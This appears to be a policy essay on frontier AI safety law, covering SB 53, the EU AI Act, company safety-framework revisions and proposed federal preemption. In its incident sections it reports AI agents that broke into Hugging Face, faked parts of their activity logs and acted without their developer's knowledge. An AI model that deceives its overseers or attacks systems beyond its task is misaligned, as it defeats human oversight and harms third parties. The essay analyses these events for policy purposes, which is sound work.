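Safety staff can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can seek fines for other violations, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for bigger companies. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that the law's duties suddenly make an emergency-management office an important regulator of frontier AI.

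The main criticism of SB 53 is that it does not define what level of safety is sufficient. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises to test its models only when it thinks this appropriate. If neither hires a laboratory, the state can fine only the first. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

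So the law gives a company some reason to promise less. The smoke-alarm rule gave careful landlords a number to fall back to, but SB 53 has no such number, and each company sets its own. As a partial safeguard, SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claims to run tests it does not run can therefore be liable even if its framework never mentions them, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

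Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakness to technology industry lobbying. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends the law, arguing that mandated transparency is the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings predicts that the biggest change will be cultural, as customers, investors and acquirers come to expect risk assessments even from start-ups the law does not cover.

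Other states have copied the approach. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for them when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and gave a new office in its financial regulator the job of overseeing developers.

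Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm to the public) if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Most large developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is closer to a required level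 of safety than anything in SB 53. But each company proposes its own test of what is acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office has to decide whether to challenge it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that answers a request for documents with false or incomplete information also risks a fine. The Commission keeps most of its correspondence with companies confidential, and four months is too short to judge how it will use its powers.

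### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

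Separating its voluntary policy from its compliance framework lets a company keep making ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it falls short of one. It also means the law does little to enforce those promises. California can punish Anthropic for breaching the compliance framework, but probably not for breaching the voluntary policy, unless the company misleads the public about it.

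Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon practices they had adopted voluntarily. In February 2026 it publicly dropped the best-known promise in its own policy. In the old policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. In the new one, it promises to delay a highly capable model as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

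Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, began by disliking the change and ended up more positive. They had several objections:

- Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.
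- Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding anything in return.
- Protection of model weights against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.
- If Anthropic thinks that companies can only make such promises together, it should push harder for regulation.
- The company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and an independent review of its risk reports happens only in narrow circumstances.

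Williams and Freund point out in the policy's favour that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they proved more effective and cost about the same. It also began publishing a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The pledge already had an escape clause for cases where a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, and the company widened that clause in the policy's second version. They concluded that it was better to be honest than to retain a promise the company would not follow in practice.

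That argument depends heavily on whether Anthropic would have broken its promise. The training pauses of 2026 came after the assessment and lasted weeks, so they show that a leading developer can stop briefly but are weak evidence of how it would have handled a pledge that might have required stopping for years. The argument about honesty also does not explain why the company could not have kept a smaller promise, such as pausing for a fixed period. Williams and Freund themselves thought it could have offered more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

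SB 53 would not have stopped the revision even if Anthropic had put the pledge in its compliance framework. The law would only have required the company to justify the change, and Anthropic published a long justification anyway. The law could have mattered if Anthropic had broken the pledge while it was still in the framework.

The risk reports that Anthropic publishes are evidence that a company will still do more than the law requires. Williams and Freund think the reports contain much the same information as the summaries that California receives in confidence. The law may even have helped, because a company that has to assess these risks for the state can publish its findings with little extra work.

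### What companies changed in their frameworks

To find out how far companies explain such revisions, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company or what would follow from a test result. He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, disclosed the change.

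Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly identified 36% of these changes. For another 34%, they gave only the general kind of commitment that had changed, or did not say in which direction it had changed. They did not mention the remaining 30%. Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of material changes are "silent", combines the last two groups. In one partly disclosed change, in September 2025, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from the definition of a substantial acceleration in its threshold for models that speed up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

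Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The gap almost disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure.

The 75% figure covers only existing commitments, so it doesn't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. Companies also added 173 commitments, and these together with the strengthened ones slightly outnumber the 230 reductions. Both added and weakened commitments may be trivial. The table lists the revisions by date, and SB 53 took effect between the sixth and the seventh.

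| Revision | Date | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Material changes not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI (second draft) | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account published |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
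| xAI | December 30, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account published |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |
| Naver | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Companies did not become more open about material changes after SB 53 began requiring a justification for them in January 2026. The share of material changes they did not clearly identify rose from 60% to 67%. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. This result depends heavily on Anthropic, without which the share fell from 76% to 60%. Zhu warns that there were too few revisions to show what the law caused.

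Additions changed more, rising from 52 commitments in the six revisions before SB 53 took effect to 121 in the six after. The law could well have this effect, because it makes companies describe their approach to ten subjects, including any they had not addressed before. But nearly half of the later additions are Meta's. Naver's are overcounted, because its older framework survives only as a summary, and SB 53 may not cover Naver, a South Korean company.

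Companies also wrote some of the versions from before the dividing date with these laws in mind, since the EU's duties began in August 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. xAI issued its December framework two days before the California deadline, and it was the only one of xAI's four revisions that improved more commitments than it weakened. No revision in the study is late enough to show the effect of the EU's fines.

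Microsoft's revision contains the clearest sign of a company reducing a safety commitment to match a legal minimum. The company had promised to discuss ways to improve its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU's Code both call for a review at least once a year. The change is minor, and in the same revision Microsoft strengthened four commitments and added eight.

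xAI's June 2026 revision may show something similar. Its December framework had required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release. The revision replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether each "systemic risk", the EU's term, was acceptable. The old limit was not demanding, but outsiders could check it, and they cannot easily check the new wording.

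Zhu found no published explanation for any of the 44 material changes xAI made to its framework in June. If xAI did not publish explanations elsewhere, it appears to have breached SB 53, which requires a justification for any material modification of the framework. The statute does not define "material", and Zhu applies his own definition to single commitments rather than to a framework as a whole. Still, 44 such changes together very likely amount to a material modification.

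Language models did the study's first round of coding and all the checks on it, and Zhu was the only person who coded any commitments. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed, but poorly on whether the company had announced the change clearly or only in part. The 64% figure is therefore less reliable than the 75%. It also falls to 49% if whole sections are counted instead of single commitments. Every commitment counts equally, so Anthropic's pause pledge has the same weight as Microsoft's six-monthly discussion. Like Stelling and colleagues' scores, the study measures what companies promised rather than what they did.

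Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would do this almost automatically. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions, but did not for its largest, in February 2026. When it revised the policy slightly in April, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left two unclear.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's compliance framework in the same way. The company has revised it three times and lists the changes, but it has removed the earlier versions from the hosting site, and SB 53 does not explicitly require old versions to stay online. Anthropic changed thresholds in the framework in June and July 2026, and it said the July change was made to match its voluntary policy. In this case, the company's voluntary policy determined part of its legal minimum.

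### Alleged breaches and incidents that nobody had to report

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model deceiving or working against its developer. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

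The dispute shows how much a company gains under such a law by writing its framework loosely. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had kept the promise. Ordinary safety laws have ambiguities too, but the companies they regulate do not write them and cannot later delete an inconvenient sentence. Still, before 2026 the dispute would have been only about OpenAI's reputation, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General could take it to court.

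The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested the reporting rule. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. access to, or theft of, model weights that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk (mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage);
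3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most of the listed categories do not apply because nobody was hurt. The deception category comes closest, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But they did so during a hacking test, and the state would also have had to conclude that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to Mission Local, the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents, also fell outside SB 53's reporting rule.

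A law meant to give officials early warning of a disaster therefore did not apply to some of the clearest warnings so far. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but a definition that leaves out hundreds of agents attacking another company without their developer's knowledge is harder to defend. The EU's Code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious incident involving a cyberattack.

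State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, though he has an interest in saying so. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A reporting duty might have revealed the problem sooner, since OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits. The outside investigators who examined the hack had to accept OpenAI's terms. They looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

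Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, which could extend beyond the reporting rule because SB 53 also penalises a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. A $1 million fine would mean little to OpenAI, but a finding that it had broken its own safety rules could matter to investors and to people suing the company.

It is hard to say whether companies generally comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework, but not its incident reports or summaries of internal risks, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymised report on incidents, and the Attorney General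 must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The office may have almost nothing to report if few incidents meet the definition, so a short report would not mean that little had gone wrong.

### Whether California's minimum is rising

If SB 53's legal minimum is a first step, as its defenders hope, the events of 2026 should have led California to raise it. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But its built-in update procedure covers only the three definitions that determine which companies the law applies to: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators whether to change them. The procedure does not require the department to consider whether the companies should do more, or whether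 the definition of an incident is too narrow.

Any stricter duty therefore needs a new law. California's legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on August 31, 2026, including some on AI auditing, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits. Child safety is a different risk, but the law could still help with frontier models, because any law that requires AI audits gives auditors customers. Anthropic has argued that it cannot rely more widely on outside review because few established organisations can do it.

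The state followed with an order in September and broad recommendations for AI safety legislation on November 18. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Safety standards would address the main criticism of SB 53, because companies would have to meet a level they had not chosen themselves. The recommendations came about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for a government. But they are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and a new legislature will decide whether to act on them.

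Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, also treat the law as a first step. They describe an approach in which legislators trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. They argue that this produces the evidence officials need to write better rules, and that California will have to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it learns of serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. One writer has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, both of which the law concerns.

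The incidents of 2026 partly support their argument. A real case fell outside the state's reporting rule, which showed officials that the rule was too narrow, and within months they were proposing something stronger. But they learned of the case from public disclosures, not from anything SB 53 required a company to send them. So far, the law has been more useful for revealing its own gaps than for collecting evidence about risks.

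OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the hack, according to Mission Local. In June, however, OpenAI had proposed a federal law that would adopt the main state laws, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, and then prevent states from regulating further. The plan, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism", would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

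Such a law would extend the existing minimum to every state and probably be harder to weaken than any one state's version. But every later improvement would depend on Congress. California can correct its definition of a safety incident in a single legislative session. If a federal statute had copied that definition before July 2026 and barred states from going further, the mistake would have lasted until both chambers agreed to fix it.

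## Which posture AI safety advocates should choose

AI safety advocates, who press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, can keep a law pending as a threat, accept a modest law now, hold out for a demanding one, or seek a modest law with built-in increases in its requirements.

Hardly any AI safety advocates campaign for a threat of regulation that isn't meant to end in a law. The best argument for doing so is Wu's, that officials should prefer threats while an industry is changing fast. Recent history gives it some support, since American developers wrote their first safety frameworks before any American statute required one. Advocates who keep the threat open don't have to guess which rule will still make sense in two years, and companies can't aim for the legal minimum if none has been set.

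After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener wrote a more modest bill, SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Newsom signed. A modest law is therefore more likely to be enacted than a demanding one. It also binds companies that made no promises and stays in force after the governor who signed it leaves office.

PauseAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on how to control advanced AI since the early 2000s, want governments to agree to halt development of superhuman AI. If such systems would probably escape human control, a duty to publish a safety framework would hardly change the outcome. It may even do harm by persuading voters that the government has dealt with the problem. On this view, advocates should use the limited public attention they get only to push for a law that would work.

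Schuett and colleagues, and the Carnegie report on SB 53, come closest to recommending a modest law that tightens over time. Such a law could include a review date, which obliges officials to reconsider the rule by a set time; a delegated power, which lets an agency tighten the rule without another vote; or a trigger, which automatically imposes a stricter duty when a specified event occurs. Each of these lets advocates use their current majority to get part of what would otherwise require a second majority.

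### An illustrative sum

The table compares the postures in invented units of safety effort. It assumes that:

- a threat produces 8 units a year and has a 40% chance of lapsing each year, after which firms do nothing extra;
- a modest law produces 5 units a year and has a 5% yearly chance of repeal;
- a modest law with a review is the same, except that there is an even chance the review raises the requirement to 8 units from the fourth year;
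- a demanding law would produce 10 units a year, but has only a 15% chance of passing each year, starting from the second, and the same 5% chance of repeal afterwards.

| Posture | Expected total after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threat open | 8.0 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| Modest law now | 5.0 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 40.1 |
| Modest law with a review | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 47.9 |
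| Hold out for a demanding law | 0 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 40.1 |

The threat leads the modest law for three years and falls behind in the fourth. Both rates are rough guesses with some basis in past data. A 40% annual chance of lapsing gives a threat an average life of two and a half years, close to the 29 months that the average federal proposal in Chang and colleagues' data spent pending, though most of those proposals became rules. The 5% annual chance of repeal is slightly below the peak rate that Ragusa found for Congress repealing major provisions of landmark laws.

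The better choice depends on a few assumptions. If the threat has only a 20% chance of lapsing each year, it stays ahead of the law until the eighth year. If firms keep up 2 units of effort a year after either the threat or the law is gone, the two are nearly level after five years, at 23.8 and 23.6 units. If the dangerous period is the next two years, the threat is better whatever happens later, with 12.8 units to the law's 9.8.

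Holding out for the demanding law takes ten years to catch up with passing the modest one, even assuming that the modest law would end any chance of the demanding one. If some chance remained, the modest law would still be ahead at ten years. People who hold out can reply that the units are not equally valuable. If nothing short of a halt prevents a disaster, the first 5 units are worth almost nothing, and the table's totals are misleading. This disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which evidence about regulation can't settle.

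### Whether a small step reduces demand for a bigger one

The sum leaves out any effect that modest action has on public support for a law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), which reports experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

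That is the forestalling strategy from the economists' models, working on the people firms need to satisfy. It suggests that advocates should worry more about a pledge that all the leading developers sign, such as the White House Accord, than about one company's policy. But answers in an experiment about the environment may not reliably predict what a legislator does after an AI agent has broken into another company's systems.

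In *Convincing Conservatives* (2021), Ash Gillis and colleagues found evidence of an effect in the other direction, that action by private companies can increase American conservatives' support for limiting climate change. Both results can be right, because supporting the goal is not the same as supporting a law. Voluntary action may persuade people who doubted there was a problem, while satisfying people who already believed in it. If so, a safety framework helps advocates with sceptical legislators but hurts them with sympathetic ones.

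Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, expected them to make effective regulation more likely. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it harder. He also hoped the public would demand more safety than developers would volunteer. The record so far partly supports him. California turned the companies' practice into law, and federal drafters then copied parts of California's text. But the resulting laws require little more than the leading companies were already doing, which is also what a successful attempt to soften them would produce.

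### The case for acting early and the case against

Anthropic argued in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* (2024) that governments should act within 18 months, mainly because a government that waits for a disaster will probably write a bad law in a hurry. It wanted simple, narrow rules that would make companies publish their safety policies and give them incentives to make those policies good. It preferred a federal law but thought states might have to act if Congress was too slow. Anthropic stood to benefit, since a law requiring what it already did would bind its rivals and change little for Anthropic. Its argument doesn't depend on its motives, though, and the history of derivatives dealers supports it, because Congress imposed capital requirements on them only after a crisis.

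The 18 months ended in April 2026 with no federal law. In June, the Commerce Department improvised, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The ban in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

But early rules can write an early misunderstanding into law. The incident definitions of 2026 show how easily this happens. SB 53's definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A federal draft published in June, a month before the break-in became public, left out models that deceive their developers, yet the agents in the break-in turned out to have faked some of their logs. The shutdown bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote in response may have a similar gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured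 testing, but the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

A mistake of this kind matters much less if someone can correct it. California's definition binds only California, and New York, Illinois or Congress can write a better one. Lock-in is mainly a risk if a federal law stops the states from writing their own.

### The federal trade

Companies want one set of national rules, and advocates want duties that no state can repeal and that a federal agency can enforce, so each side could give the other something. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association's own economist assumed.

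On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a trade in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one that meets minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
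| Outside checks | A licensed auditor reviews large developers every six months | Large developers have a yearly compliance audit; a licensed assessor also reports on very large ones at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws displaced | Any that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models | Those that put new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
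| For how long | Three years | No end date |

The draft and the FRONTIER Act would both allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Neither requires that an incident hurt someone to be reportable, so each is broader than SB 53 on the point that mattered in July. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, notes that the draft left out deception by a model. The FRONTIER Act restored it.

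The draft would have replaced California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock (2026) thinks it would almost certainly also have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data, and the act Colorado passed in May. Laws on children's use of chatbots might have been overridden too, if a company could obey them only by training its model differently. Courts tend to look at what a state law does, however it is worded. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do.

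Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good. He credited it with building up a federal agency before a crisis and letting that agency write rules. Illinois will require audits, but companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to set standards. Auditors may therefore compete by being lenient. A federal licence could prevent this.

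He objects to the three-year freeze on state laws. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Congress might lock in a framework that suited 2026 and then fail to improve it, while states could not pass the stronger laws that more capable models would require from 2027 to 2029. He would have accepted a freeze limited to the subjects the federal law covered. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

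Even with the three-year limit, a company could rely on having no new state duties during a period when many forecasters expect the most dangerous models to appear. State powers would then return unless Congress acted, but industry would have had three years to lobby for an extension.

### What the FRONTIER Act repaired and what it made worse

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the subject-by-subject trade Bullock wanted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the Act limits preemption to the functions it covers. States remain free to protect minors, regulate those who deploy AI, and apply general laws that don't target developers. The Act would also require very large developers to take enough precautions that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard SB 53 lacks.

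That standard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model is worth $500 billion to the public and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if a precaution costing $1 billion would halve the risk. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test would require the precaution. The bill itself also doesn't penalise a company for ignoring an assessor's recommendations, though the Commerce Department could write rules requiring corrective action.

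Its preemption clause has three problems for advocates:

- It has no end date. If Congress never returns to the subject, no state can require a better audit.
- It would apply from the day the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, and longer to hire a licensed assessor if none existed yet. State duties could lapse before federal ones began. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, raised this in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, while calling the bill the strongest federal proposal to date.
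- Nothing makes the preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the publication requirements as compelled speech, the ban on state versions could survive alone.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department must review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and may tighten them. It must also review the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers, but it may only raise them, which would narrow the law's coverage. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, officials could not lower the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover those models, and states could not fill the gap in the three subjects the law reserves.

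Delegated powers also depend on who holds them, since an official who can raise the minimum requirements can also lower them or leave them alone. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Increases that depend on a willing official are therefore as vulnerable to elections as regulatory threats are.

The emergency orders would replace an improvised threat with a formal one. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, renewable on fresh evidence. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. But these orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get a hearing and a judge, so officials could no longer improvise as they did in June. Advocates who value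 an unpredictable threat should count this as a loss, though a power that officials can use lawfully and repeatedly is probably worth more.

### Where the bill stands, and what advocates can ask for

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one. She has not released the text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

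Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so to pass a bill they will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and then President Trump's signature. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill with a federal floor gives industry much less of what it wants, so it may win neither the Republican votes nor the signature. A bill with a ceiling would now have trouble in the House. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject one. Some conservatives also oppose a ceiling, including Representative Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Keith quotes three panellists from a debate on December 1, and none was confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year.

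This puts advocates in a fairly strong position to refuse a bad trade. State legislatures meet in January, Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and California's governor has just recommended safety standards. State action isn't guaranteed, though. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

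On this section's figures, a modest law that tightens in steps is the best choice unless the danger is very near or no modest rule could reduce it. Advocates should seek such a law from the states now, and from Congress if the terms are right. A federal law should displace a state duty only after the matching federal duty has begun, and should either leave stronger state laws alone or let its preemption expire. If preemption expires while the federal duties remain, companies will need a new vote in Congress to keep their single rulebook, and advocates can ask for something in return.

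Of these steps, triggers depend least on officials, but they need careful design. If audits became compulsory once a company reported an incident, companies would have a reason not to report. A trigger should be something outsiders can observe, such as a date, a company's revenue or a public breach. A legislature can still postpone a date, as the EU did, but it has to vote to do so.

### What each posture needs from insiders and campaigners

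To keep a regulatory threat credible, campaigners need a sponsor and a text ready in every session, because a company will notice when they stop. Company staff can make the safety effort outlast the threat by directing it toward measures that are hard to undo. They are also the only people who can say early whether a company is keeping an unenforceable promise, and they need legal protection to do so. The June draft would have protected employees who reported a breach of federal law. That protection is useless while there is no law to breach, and Bullock argues that legal work on frontier models could create serious dangers.

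A modest law needs people who will use it. Under SB 53, if a safety researcher gets a specific test written into their company's framework, the Attorney General can enforce it. People outside the company need to compare each version of the framework with the last and complain when the company breaks its commitments, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. A few careful readers can do this without a mass movement.

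Advocates who hold out for a demanding law need a movement that can go years without a victory. They also need engineers who will testify that a strict standard is feasible, as catalyst suppliers could in the 1970s. Employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, but it is harder to tell a legislature that one's employer could do more.

Raising minimum rules step by step requires patience with procedure. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and to decide who can be licensed as an assessor and on what terms. Companies would send lawyers and engineers to argue over each definition. Advocates would need people who know which tests are informative, many of whom work for the companies. They would also need money for staff after the bill has passed and donors have moved on.
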